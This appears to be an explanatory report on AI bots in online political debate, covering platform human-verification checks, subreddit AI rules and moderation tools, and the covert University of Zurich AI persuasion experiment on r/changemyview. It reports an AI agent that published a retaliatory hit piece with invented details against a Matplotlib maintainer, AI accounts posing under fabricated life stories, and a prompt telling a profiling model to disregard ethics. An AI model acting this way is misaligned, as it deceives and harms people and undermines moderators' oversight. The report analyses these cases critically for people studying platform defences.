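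Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* explains that this traffic comes mostly from the crawler that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, so it falls whenever Yandex goes offline and is not a measure of social media accounts. The firm also tested the claim directly by comparing activity in AfD-related communities on October 11 with the previous Sunday. Posts fell 4 percent, from 42,040 to 40,365, and active accounts fell from 1,037 to 1,022. The Sunday total had moved by as much as 38 percent in the previous 11 weeks, so the drop was well within normal variation. None of the Western communities named in the posts lost its active accounts or heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking spaces.

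Graphika's result undermines the claim that the strikes silenced these accounts, but it does not show that the communities contain no Russian accounts. *Gekaufte Mehrheit* (Deilmann, 2026), an article for the German campaign group Campact, notes that many networks working for the Kremlin or in its interest operate outside Russia. Those networks could have kept operating during an outage at Yandex.

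Reddit's figure of 100,000 bot accounts removed per day is also a poor guide to who is taking part in political arguments. Reddit often removes these accounts before anyone sees a post from them, and the figure doesn't include the bots that remain. CyberInsider describes the total as covering bot and spam accounts, many of which probably have nothing to do with politics or language models.

### Checking that a person is present

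When an account's behaviour is suspicious but inconclusive, a platform can ask it to show that a human is using it. Reddit looks for signs of automation, such as software that browses the site like a person but isn't registered as an app. It then prompts the account to "verify humanness" and may restrict it if it fails, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Huffman said such prompts would be rare and most users would never see one.

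Reddit started with checks on the user's own device, such as passkeys and Apple's Face ID facial recognition. A passkey is a cryptographic key stored on a phone, computer or security key. The user unlocks it with a face, fingerprint or PIN, and the device sends Reddit a signed response. Reddit never receives the fingerprint or face scan. In Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026), Huffman called Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint recognition, the "most lightweight" option.

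A passkey indicates that someone performed a physical action, but not that each account belongs to a different person. To establish that, Reddit is considering services such as World ID. World ID's operator, Tools for Humanity, uses a sphere called the Orb to photograph a person's face and irises and confirm that they are a unique human before issuing an ID, according to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026). The person can then prove this to a website without giving their name. Reddit considers checking government documents the worst option and intends to do so only where the law requires it, as in Britain and Australia. An outside company would do the checking, and Reddit would not receive the identity information.

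X introduced a similar process in October 2026. When its systems detect activity that suggests a bot, they send the account a liveness check (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). The user either submits a selfie video or uses Face ID or Touch ID. X plans to add the option of waving a hand in front of the camera. Liveness detection tests whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person at the sensor rather than, for example, to a photograph (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining liveness detection*).

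If the technology works, passing the check shows only that a person was present for it, not that they wrote the account's posts, agree with them or have even read them. The owner of a personal agent, for example, can record the selfie video and pass even if the agent wrote every reply. Huffman's stated aim, quoted by Slashdot, is to confirm that there is a person behind the account, not who that person is.

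Checks hinder large networks much more than single accounts, because every suspicious account needs a person's attention. Running a large network is still feasible, however, because there is a commercial market for fake accounts. Deilmann cites University of Cambridge research on how easily people can obtain fake account verifications for hundreds of platforms.

### What the checks cost in privacy

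How much privacy users give up depends on what data leaves their device. With a passkey or Face ID, the biometric data stays on the phone. A selfie video gives the platform a recording of the user's face, which is a serious concern for someone who criticises their government under a pseudonym. With the Orb, a private company photographs the user's irises, even if the websites they later visit learn nothing about them.

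Meta uses video selfies to confirm a user's identity, not just to check that the user is a living person. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* explains that its software converts the video and the account's existing photos into numerical descriptions of a face and compares them. Meta says it deletes these descriptions right after comparing them. The method requires the account to have photos of its owner, which many pseudonymous political accounts lack.

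Several Reddit users said they would leave if the site made ID checks mandatory, whatever the technical safeguards. Huffman has ruled out sitewide verification, and checks are rare, but users whom the system wrongly flags must still complete one.

### Wrongful bans and the end of Digg

In September 2026 Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, banned a small news outlet called Bureaucracy Times. In its notice, the company described the penalty as reserved for the most egregious violations but named no rule. Three days later it restored the account and wrote that a "bug in our bot mitigation system" had mistakenly identified the outlet as a bot. The outlet posted the explanation with a joke about being a machine, and a minute later it received a second, identical ban notice.

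*Truth Social Said Its Bot Detector Mistakenly Banned Us* (2026) is Bureaucracy Times' own account of being banned twice. The company admitted by email that the first ban was an error, but the outlet could not establish whether software or a person imposed the second. A successful appeal may therefore not protect an account from another ban.

Human verification doesn't always work, though it should give real people a quick way to clear themselves when they are wrongly flagged as automated. PPC Land recounts how a Reddit user lost her Instagram account after the platform made this mistake. She submitted videos of herself but did not get the account back, and she found no way to appeal to a human.

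Reddit users also worried that the company's plan to count user reports as evidence would let people who dislike a minority opinion report its supporters as bots and force them to prove they are human. Huffman's announcement did not describe specific safeguards against this. Even if only one in a hundred of Reddit's daily removals were a mistake, the site would shut out 1,000 people every day.

Digg, a link-sharing site relaunched as a competitor to Reddit, shut down in March 2026 after failing to contain a bot infestation, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*. Sites of this type rank posts by users' votes, so bots can damage them just by voting. Bots are also harder to detect on a new site, because its genuine users have little more history than the bots do. Engadget compares the spam that led to Digg's closure with what Reddit now faces from AI agents, but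 does not say how many of Digg's bots used language models. Reddit announced its own human checks later in March.

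## How communities and moderators apply their own AI rules

Reddit lets the volunteers who run each subreddit decide whether someone who has passed a human check may post a chatbot's arguments. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) says these volunteers have enormous latitude in making and enforcing rules, and Reddit reports in its *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)* that they do most of the moderation in their communities. Independent forums and Mastodon servers also set their own rules, often with only a few people to enforce them.

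### How a community arrives at a rule

Communities usually make AI rules after an incident. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed 15 moderators of subreddits that restricted AI content, and most said they had worked out their position with their members. On r/CryptoCurrency, people could at first use AI for part of a post if they disclosed it. Many didn't, the quality of posts fell, and members voted for a ban. On r/museum, where people share artworks, moderators banned AI images after users protested against them. When the moderators gradually let the images back in, users protested again.

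Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers and startup founders, enforced a ban on bots and generated comments for years before writing it down. In about 2025 its moderator dang said the site had never allowed them but was reluctant to add this to the guidelines, partly because members were handling the problem well. In December 2025 a member asked in an *Ask HN* thread whether the site should forbid replies that merely report a chatbot's answer. By March 2026 the guidelines prohibited generated and AI-edited comments. A thread by usefulposter announcing this, *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, drew 4,102 points and 1,582 comments in about a day.

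### How common the rules are

Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024) collected the published rules of English-language subreddits for *AI Rules?* in July 2023 and again in November 2024. Among the 227,737 subreddits present both times, the share with a rule about AI rose from 0.6 to 1.2 percent. Among the largest 1 percent, it rose from 8.4 to 17.1 percent. Both shares are probably higher now, since the second count came before most of the AI agents described in this report and before r/changemyview learned of the Zurich experiment.

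Fifty-five percent of the rules were flat bans, 24 percent were bans with exceptions, and 18 percent required disclosure, with some overlap between the categories. Most were not written with political argument in mind. About 57 percent concerned images or art, while 7 percent specifically mentioned text and 3 percent mentioned bots.

Politics subreddits were less likely than others to have an AI rule. The published percentages imply that about 1 percent of politics subreddits with written rules had one, compared with about 4 percent of all subreddits with written rules. Some of the rest may still have restricted AI through a general bot ban, which the researchers did not count as an AI rule, or in a wiki or announcement, since the researchers checked only official rules lists. They also note that a community may have no rule because its members already agree.

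The number of AI rules is also a poor guide to the amount of AI text. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) estimated that machine-written text was marginal overall in 51 subreddits between 2022 and 2024, but reached 9 percent in some communities in some months. A small fraction of users often posted most of it. It was more common in subreddits for technical knowledge and social support, although Lloyd and colleagues found that support communities were among the least likely to have AI rules.

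Some communities have rules that protect AI content. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), a study of creative subreddits, found that r/aiArt forbids users to question whether someone made an image with AI, and r/aianimeart accepts only AI-generated work. New bans have also continued to appear. *Reddit Open Source Forum Bans AI And Demands Users Speak English* (Velasco, October 2026) reported that Reddit's open-source software community had moved to stop people posting projects coded with AI.

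### Why moderators want them

The moderators in the 2023 interviews objected to AI content mainly because it was often bad, replaced the human contact people had come for, and made existing abuse harder to control. Those who ran large news and politics subreddits mostly gave the last reason. A moderator of r/news worried more about people "creating a veneer of legitimacy for bad actors" than about a stray AI post staying up for a few hours. The same moderator described an attempt to sway a narrative with accounts that had first built a good reputation through automated comments.

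A moderator of r/politics associated AI text with trolling, or with users who had "outsourced" a comment they wanted to make. Moderators of r/changemyview objected that a debate needs someone who holds the opinion, and one asked how members could change a person's view "when you haven't actually stated your view at all". But they also thought AI could help weak writers and non-native speakers, as long as the words remained sufficiently the writer's own.

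Lloyd and colleagues rated both r/changemyview moderators' concern about AI as low. One expected AI to make trolling easier but thought the moderators would cope, because trolls on the subreddit were not hard to spot. The Zurich team's personas later posted plausible arguments instead of trolling, and the moderators learned about them only when the researchers told them.

### What the rules cover

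Communities that restrict AI differ on whether disclosure makes it acceptable:

| Community | Purpose | Rule on AI text | Does disclosure make it acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/changemyview | Debating opinions | No undisclosed AI content or bots | Apparently |
| LessWrong | Essays and discussion, much of it about AI | AI passages may skip the usual quality standards if labelled and set apart | Yes |
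| Hacker News | Discussing technology and other news | No generated or AI-edited comments | No |
| r/WritingPrompts | Practising fiction | No AI use (as of 2023) | No |
| r/RealOrAI | Judging whether images, video and audio are real | No AI text in comments | No |
| r/MyBoyfriendIsAI | Discussing relationships with chatbots | Posts at least 95 percent human-written | No, except in designated threads |

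The r/changemyview moderators' statement, quoted by Search Engine Journal, bars "undisclosed AI generated content or bots". It is unclear whether "undisclosed" also applies to "bots". If it does, the declared housing bot from the earlier example could argue there, but if it doesn't, the subreddit bans all bots. The group running the bot would be wise to ask the moderators first.

An archived version of LessWrong's policy allows unedited AI output if it is in a labelled, collapsible section and the post makes sense without it. Someone arguing about rents could attach a chatbot's summary of the research for readers who want it, but would still have to make the argument themselves.

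Hacker News is stricter than r/changemyview because its guidelines reserve the site for conversation between humans. Its rule even bars people from asking a chatbot to fix the grammar in an argument they wrote themselves, which r/changemyview's moderators were willing to tolerate. A ban on AI editing is very hard to enforce, since a lightly corrected comment may show no sign of it.

Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI welcome AI into their private lives but don't want it to write their discussions. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) describes the 95 percent requirement as a way of keeping those discussions human. A community can therefore ban AI text without being hostile to AI in general.

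### From report to appeal

A case usually begins when a member reports a comment or a filter flags it. A moderator then reads the comment and looks at the account. In the interviews, moderators mentioned stock phrases, factual errors, and a sudden difference between a user's posts and their replies as signs of AI use. Comparing the two has become harder since Reddit let users hide their posting histories. Six of the 15 moderators had also pasted suspicious text into outside detection tools, although they knew these were unreliable.

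The evidence is often inconclusive. An r/changemyview moderator said the team always tried to talk to the user before deciding, and one from r/explainlikeimfive said they might watch an account for some time. If the moderators are convinced, they can remove the comment, ban the account from the subreddit, or both. A banned user can appeal by private message, but the appeal goes to the same team that imposed the ban.

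Volunteer moderators may need help from Reddit's staff when many accounts arrive at once. A moderator of r/AskHistorians recalled that a 2023 bot attack using ChatGPT became unmanageable within the subreddit, and that the team reported it to Reddit.

Seven moderators said AI content had decreased after they introduced a rule. Nobody checked this independently, and some users may have become better at hiding their AI use. An r/explainlikeimfive moderator thought a rule might stop some ordinary users but noted, "Bots obviously don't read rules."

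### Moderation tools

Many subreddits automatically hold or remove posts from accounts that are too new or have too little karma, the points users earn when others vote for their posts. A threshold of 30 days and 100 karma, for example, prevents someone from posting with a fake account on the day they open it, but it also blocks a real person who joined to comment on this week's election. Operators can get around the threshold by letting their accounts age and collecting karma with harmless comments, as the accounts on r/news did.

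Reddit wants communities to rely less on these thresholds. In *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, Hutchinson (2026) quotes the company calling them "invisible barriers" for new users and promising better automatic detection instead. Removing the thresholds before that detection works would make banned bots easier to replace.

Moderators apply many of these thresholds with Automod, a program that checks every new post against conditions they write. It can hold any comment containing a phrase that chatbots often use. Automod is fast and consistent, but it can't distinguish a comment that uses the phrase from one that makes fun of it. MIT Technology Review (2019) described a study in which Shagun Jhaver and three colleagues interviewed 16 moderators about the program and found that people still had to correct its mistakes.

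Some subreddits also use Bot Bouncer, a volunteer-built app that lets them act on a shared list of suspected bots, so their moderators don't each have to investigate the same account. If a real person is listed by mistake, they can be banned from many communities at once.

Reddit's Post Guidance can warn people before they publish a post that a link in it breaks a subreddit's rules, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of online health communities, suggests a tag that discourages AI replies to a particular post, especially one asking for personal experience. On a political forum, a tenant who wanted to hear from other tenants could use such a tag, though it would only influence people willing to respect it.

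#### Rules Hub

In August 2026 Reddit announced wider access to Rules Hub, which uses a language model to judge whether a post violates the intent of a subreddit's rule. Moderators write the rule in plain language and choose whether the system sends a suspected violation to them for review, filters it, or removes it. They can try the rule on old posts first and inspect logs of the system's actions. Horne (2026) reported in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* that moderators from more than 700 communities had tested it. Reddit made Rules Hub available to new subreddits but said it was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated ones.

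Rules Hub could make a political subreddit's rule against personal attacks easier to enforce, because a model can detect an insult that contains no banned words. It is less suited to enforcing a rule against AI text, because it would have the same weaknesses as the text classifiers described above.

Moderators have also complained that Rules Hub covers too little. Scott's news brief *Reddit mods*, credited partly to an AI writer, quotes one who called Automod "load bearing" and said Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. Reddit intends to replace Automod's enforcement functions eventually, but The Next Web reports that the company has promised not to change the existing functions until moderators have helped test the replacements.

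*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) raises the longer-term concern that moderators who let a model apply their rules will lose their knowledge of what those rules mean in their community, because they learn this by applying the rules themselves. Moderators may also keep the model's exact instructions secret to make evasion harder, or reword a rule because the model misapplies it. Members could then see a public rule that no longer fully explains why their posts are removed.

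### When the banned account argues back

In a September 7 post for the Mastodon server Toot Wales, jaz (2026) described an AI agent that had tried to create an account there. Unlike the scripted bots of the 2010s, the agent appealed its suspension. "I believe I was compliant with your policies," it wrote. It listed the activities the server's policy prohibited, such as mirroring content and posting hashtags automatically, and denied doing any of them. It also emailed the server's help line. The post does not mention how the appeal ended or whether the agent had posted about politics.

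The agent's appeal relied on treating the policy's examples as a complete list. Those examples describe older bots that copied material, so an agent that wrote original posts might do nothing on the list. A community can close this gap by requiring a person to operate each account, instead of listing what a bot may not do.

Moderators can assume that a person who writes a long ban appeal cares about the result, but an AI agent can write one in seconds and answer every reply. If a volunteer has to read them all, a few persistent agents could delay the appeals of people banned by mistake. A forum could limit each account to one appeal, or require a check that the user is human before reading it, although the agent's owner could pass the check.

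A banned account may also appear to have supporters. In *community forum moderation* (2026), the blog computer etiquette answers a forum moderator who had politely removed a new member's apparently AI-written post. The member protested, and several new accounts soon appeared in support. The blog advised the moderator to publish a short policy against bots and multiple accounts, delete accounts where necessary, and give anyone removed by mistake a way to make contact. The story comes from one reader's letter, which does not establish that the new accounts were bots. A moderator who treats sudden support as the community's opinion could reverse a sound decision.

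One dispute over a project's AI rules concerned software, not politics. Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting tool, requires a human who understands the changes to be involved in any new code. When an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted code, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request under that policy. In February 2026 the agent took its complaint about the rejection outside the project.

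The agent responded with a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh's account, describes how the agent searched his past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy, looked up personal information and presented invented details as fact. The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and claimed he had rejected the code because he had decided that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

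Shambaugh thought that probably no human had told the agent to write the post. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people use to run agents on their own computers, often with little supervision. He later published a follow-up titled "The Operator Came Forward". Whatever role the operator played, the case shows that an agent can publicly retaliate against a volunteer who enforces a rule, even when it is open about being an AI.

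A political moderator could face the same kind of attack but be accused of censorship, where Shambaugh was accused of fearing competition. Most Reddit moderators have some protection because they use pseudonyms, but people who run local forums or small Mastodon servers under their own names are more exposed.

### The cost to volunteers and to people wrongly accused

An AI comment takes seconds to produce, but a moderator may have to read it closely, check its claims and go through the account's history. If a political subreddit received 5,000 comments a day and members reported 2 percent of them as AI, reviewing those 100 reports at three minutes each would take five hours a day, not counting appeals. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) found that members expect volunteers to be mainly responsible for checking where content came from, and described the enforcement of AI rules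 as highly unstable.

Moderators under pressure have good reason to use shortcuts to identify AI writing, but these can be unfair. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites research showing that detectors flag non-native English writers more often than others, and notes that autistic people have reported similar problems. Human judgement may be no fairer. Most of the moderators Lloyd and colleagues interviewed were confident in their methods and unaware that these might be biased. The study did not measure how often the moderators were right.

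A civil servant who has just joined Reddit to argue about a housing plan might be mistaken for an AI-driven account because she writes formally, her account is new and she knows the policy in unusual detail. Removing one of her comments does her little harm if a moderator explains why and restores it when she objects. A permanent ban is much harder to justify on style alone, especially where several subreddits share their bans.

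Members can help by reporting suspicious comments, but public accusations cause problems. An r/politics moderator considered it uncivil to call someone's comment AI-written, since this gives people an easy way to dismiss an opponent without answering the argument. On r/RealOrAI, anyone who claims an item is AI-made must explain why, according to *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026). A political forum could ask for the same explanation in private reports, which would give moderators something to check and keep the accusation out of the thread.

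## The secret AI accounts on r/changemyview

Private reports help moderators only if a member becomes suspicious. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted more than 1,500 comments written by language models, apparently nearly all on r/changemyview and many under invented identities. No user is known to have exposed the accounts. The subreddit had about 3.8 million subscribers and banned undisclosed AI content.

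Many of the comments were about politics, including housing, diversity programmes and the war in Ukraine. Others were about unrelated subjects, such as the merits of Costco's roast chicken.

### How the accounts worked

The team described its method in an anonymous draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). A program collected new posts, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet removed any that could not be answered without knowledge of events after 2023. The program then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

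- **Generic:** the models saw only the post's title and text.
- **Personalised:** another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The models writing the reply received these guesses as well as the post.
- **Community aligned:** the reply came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

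For each post, the system produced 16 drafts. A language model compared them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

The researchers said that they wrote none of the comments but reviewed all of them for harmful content. Their plan for the study, which the political scientist Kevin Munger quotes in *do not worry about ethical implications*, allowed review "before or shortly after" a comment went up. Under the plan, reviewers were to delete any comment that mentioned being AI-generated.

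The software developer Simon Willison reported in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) that the models' instructions banned lying about facts and real events but allowed them to make up a persona with past experiences. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another claimed to be a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and a third said it worked at a domestic violence shelter. An account arguing about immigration invented a Hispanic wife and an immigration history for her parents.

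The prompt for the profiling model also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, and said that the model did not need to worry about ethics or privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

### How many comments there were

Published counts of the accounts' comments differ. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025) gives 1,783 and quotes the researchers as saying they had earned 137 deltas. Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of the comments, in which Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) counts 1,532 comments by 33 accounts. The draft paper gives neither total but reports that the accounts answered 1,061 posts. The team analysed only 478 of these because it dropped every post that was later deleted.

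The archive is missing 251 comments, most of them probably because they were deleted. Hundreds of the comments disappeared from Reddit overnight after the experiment became public, and the archive also lacks one of the 34 accounts the team created.

The gap between the archive's 1,515 threads and the draft's 1,061 posts is harder to explain. The draft describes the experiment as still running, so it may leave out the last weeks. The team may also have excluded posts answered by accounts that Reddit had hidden, since nobody could have seen those replies. A few threads may come from other subreddits, because Jaidka and Ahmed's table lists five.

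The accounts posted 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, so they almost never commented twice in the same discussion. The experiment therefore tested single opening replies and shows little about how well a model argues once someone responds.

### The reported advantage over humans

All three conditions earned deltas much more often than human comments did:

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Share of experienced debaters with a lower rate |
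|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 98% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 96% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 75% |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2–3% | – |

This is the source of the claim that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. The team also said the models did better than "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness", although by its own figures about 2 percent of experienced debaters outperformed the best AI condition.

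Profiling users made little or no measurable difference. With about 160 posts in each condition, the gap between 18.0 and 16.8 percent is roughly two deltas, well within chance. News reports often presented the personalised replies as the most persuasive, and the profiling drew some of the strongest criticism, but the experiment provides no good evidence that profiling helped. The model trained on the subreddit's successful comments did worst.

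#### The human baseline

The 2.7 percent figure is the share of all direct human replies to a post, including hurried ones, that led to a delta. The team counted a delta anywhere in the replies beneath a comment, which if anything favours the humans. But Munger objected that the comparison does not control for effort, because few people will write as much as a model does. The median AI comment in the archive had 226 words.

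Thread size may also exaggerate the gap. Suppose one thread has 5 comments, another has 100, and each poster awards one delta. Across both threads, 2 of 105 comments earn a delta, or 1.9 percent. Someone of average ability who comments once in each thread can expect a rate of 10.5 percent, the average of a 20 percent chance in the small thread and a 1 percent chance in the large one. The AI accounts commented about once per thread, while the human baseline gives large threads more weight. The draft reports checks for topic, readability and speed of reply, but none for the number of competing comments.

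Both problems affect the comparison with individual users less. The experienced debaters in the table had each written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment and earned at least 30 deltas before that year. They presumably made more effort than the average commenter, and they spread their comments over many threads. Their percentiles are therefore better evidence than the headline ratio, although the draft does not compare these debaters with the AI on the same posts.

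The human baseline may also have included AI-assisted comments. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) pointed out that the analysis assumes nobody else on the subreddit was using AI to improve their arguments.

#### The deleted posts

The team discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had been deleted. Munger's most serious methodological objection is that the posts were deleted after the AI had replied, so the replies could have influenced which posts survived. If people who found the AI unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining sample would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. He thought this bias could explain the entire effect.

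The published numbers suggest that discarding posts could not fully explain the AI's advantage over humans. The reported rates imply about 70 deltas on the 478 remaining posts. Even if none of the discarded posts had produced a delta, the rate across all 1,061 would be 6.6 percent, still more than twice the human baseline. In that worst case, though, the AI's advantage would be far smaller than the team reported.

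The headline rate of 18 percent applies to only one condition, and only to posts that stayed up. Dividing the 137 deltas by the 1,783 comments gives 7.7 percent, but that isn't a fair measure of persuasiveness either, because some of those comments came from accounts whose posts were hidden from everyone else.

### What a delta measures

Researchers have used r/changemyview to study persuasion for about a decade. *Winning Arguments* (2016) explained that the forum is useful because people give reasons for their views, others argue with them in public, and a delta marks the arguments that succeeded, so researchers don't have to survey participants about their opinions.

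A poster can award a delta without changing sides. The draft reproduces a thread whose poster believed that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more than other teachers. The poster gave one delta in thanks for raising factors the poster had ignored, and another to a commenter who argued for paying all teachers more. Neither delta required the poster to abandon the original view, but each counts as one success, as a complete reversal would.

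Deltas also don't show how long a change of view lasted, whether it affected what the person did, or how the thread affected people who read it without posting. Those readers may be most of the audience in a political discussion. People who post on r/changemyview accept that their view may be flawed and invite others to challenge it. A comment that earns a delta from them might not persuade someone who came to X to defend a party.

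A survey scale measures the size of an opinion change directly, and in realistic conditions that change can be small. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave some participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. These participants were using a chatbot whose purpose they did not know, whereas the r/changemyview users thought they were dealing with a person, so the result does not contradict the Zurich findings. It is still a reason not to read a high delta rate as a large change in political opinion.

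### The invented life stories

Two days after first writing about the experiment, Willison also objected to its comparison of models with human commenters. The models could invent any experience that helped their argument, while honest human commenters could use only their own. The results might show that commenters who make up personal stories win more arguments than those who don't, whether they are people or models.

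A study would need AI comments without invented experiences, or human comments with them, to distinguish between the two explanations. The Zurich study cannot do this because all its conditions used AI and the draft does not report separate results for comments with and without a false biography.

Jaidka and Ahmed provide the best evidence of how often the accounts used such stories. They had a language model, Llama 3.3, label every comment in the archive:

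| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Referred to an identity or claimed one | 67.2% |
| Claimed an identity in the first person | 42.9% |
| Used personal experience as authority | 64.7% |
| Referred to outside sources, such as laws or research | 74.8% |
| Conceded or agreed with something | 72.6% |
| Disagreed, corrected or reframed | 93.3% |

First-person claims to be a lawyer, an immigrant or a survivor were therefore common enough to make Willison's explanation plausible. Jaidka and Ahmed did not test it, because they analysed only the text and did not compare the deltas earned by comments with and without such claims. The archive also does not show which condition produced a comment.

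The 67.2 percent figure combines the first-person claims with "identity targeting", which Jaidka and Ahmed found in 46.1 percent of comments. Their examples of targeting include a reply that mentioned teenagers in a discussion of mental health and one that mentioned American tourists. A comment can mention a social group without using anything the profiling model inferred about the poster, so the figure does not mean that two-thirds of the comments exploited users' personal details.

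The labels also vary in reliability. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors. For the authority labels, which include the 64.7 percent figure, they relied on an earlier validation of the same scheme on similar material.

Jaidka and Ahmed also compared the accounts with human commenters, using earlier studies of the subreddit. Most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority, and those that did relied more on personal experience than on outside sources. The AI accounts used both heavily. Their near-constant disagreement is less surprising, because r/changemyview requires every direct reply to challenge some part of the poster's view. Jaidka and Ahmed say the accounts still need to be compared with human commenters in the same threads.

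### What the filters caught and users missed

Reddit's automated filters reacted to the accounts. Vivian Ho of The Washington Post reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers set up 34 accounts and that Reddit shadowbanned 21 within the first two weeks. The remaining 13 posted about 10 to 15 comments a day. That must be their combined output, since at that rate per account they would have posted more than 15,000 comments in four months.

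The filters did not uncover the experiment, and Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company did not know about it until afterwards. A spam filter can hide an account without establishing who runs it or whether it uses a language model. Thirteen accounts were enough to complete the study, and an operator who expects to lose most new accounts can open more.

According to the researchers' own draft, r/changemyview users never raised concerns that the accounts' comments were AI-generated, though some may have had suspicions they didn't voice. The accounts were mostly well received, and the team counted more than 20,000 upvotes.

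### From the private notice to the bans

The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the planned study in April 2024 as one of four in a larger project on reducing political polarisation. It called this study "exceptionally challenging". According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

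On March 17, 2025, after collecting their data, the researchers wrote to the subreddit's moderators. They said they had hidden the use of AI because disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments. They supplied the draft and a list of accounts, and asked to debrief the members. A moderator known as LucidLeviathan told The Atlantic that the researchers were surprised by the negative reaction. The moderators asked the team to apologise publicly and not to publish, but the researchers refused.

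The moderators also filed an ethics complaint with the university. The committee replied that it had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It had no legal power to prevent publication, and thought that suppressing the study would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal.

On April 26 the moderators told the community about the AI accounts in a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database as *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They listed the 13 accounts still active and locked the accounts' comments, but left them up so that members could read them in context. They withheld the researchers' names at the research team's request.

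The post drew about 1,500 comments, and members described the experiment as "violating" and "infuriating". Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told Ho that he felt violated too. He had left most other social media because of its hostility and had come to see r/changemyview as a safe human place to exchange ideas.

Two days later Lee announced that Reddit had banned all the accounts and would send the university and the researchers "formal legal demands". He called the experiment morally and legally wrong. He did not specify the demands or immediately answer the Post's questions about them.

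On April 29 the university said that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish. They closed public access to the draft, but it still circulates because Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) links to a saved copy. The researchers later issued what they called a "full and deeply felt apology". One of them told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

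The university also disputed its responsibility. It told Swissinfo, in *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that no Zurich researchers or students took part while it was running. The notice to the moderators had described the team as University of Zurich researchers with approval from the university's review board. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation. The commissioner first had to establish whether to investigate the university or the individuals.

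Reddit told Research Live that it had refined its automated detection because of the incident (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). By late May it was also doing more to verify that users were human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). The committee promised a stricter review process and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

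### The dispute over research ethics

The researchers argued that only an experiment on unaware users could show how people respond to covert AI. Participants in a laboratory study know someone is observing them, are often paid, and may read an argument differently from someone who thinks a stranger on Reddit wrote it. A hostile government would not ask for consent, so a study that asked for it would not reproduce the threat. The researchers considered the risk small because r/changemyview users ask for arguments against their views and the AI accounts posted only 10 to 15 of the subreddit's 7,000 daily comments.

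Critics disputed both that the risk was low and that this mattered. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, wrote that deceiving an online community without consent was not low-risk and that the members' reaction showed harm. Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist, said in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025) that study participants provide a service and must be told of the risks even when these are low. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, accepted that high social value can sometimes justify deception but described informed consent as a cornerstone of research ethics.

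Parts of the researchers' defence are also hard to reconcile with the record. They said the ethics committee had reviewed and approved their approach, but they had not followed its advice on informing participants or obeying the platform's rules. They denied that their accounts were bots, saying that a person reviewed and posted each comment, but the draft describes semi-automated accounts. They also said that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, although The Decoder found that one account had argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

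The moderators added that the researchers had changed the study after the ethics review, switching from the "values based arguments" the committee had considered to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting it again.

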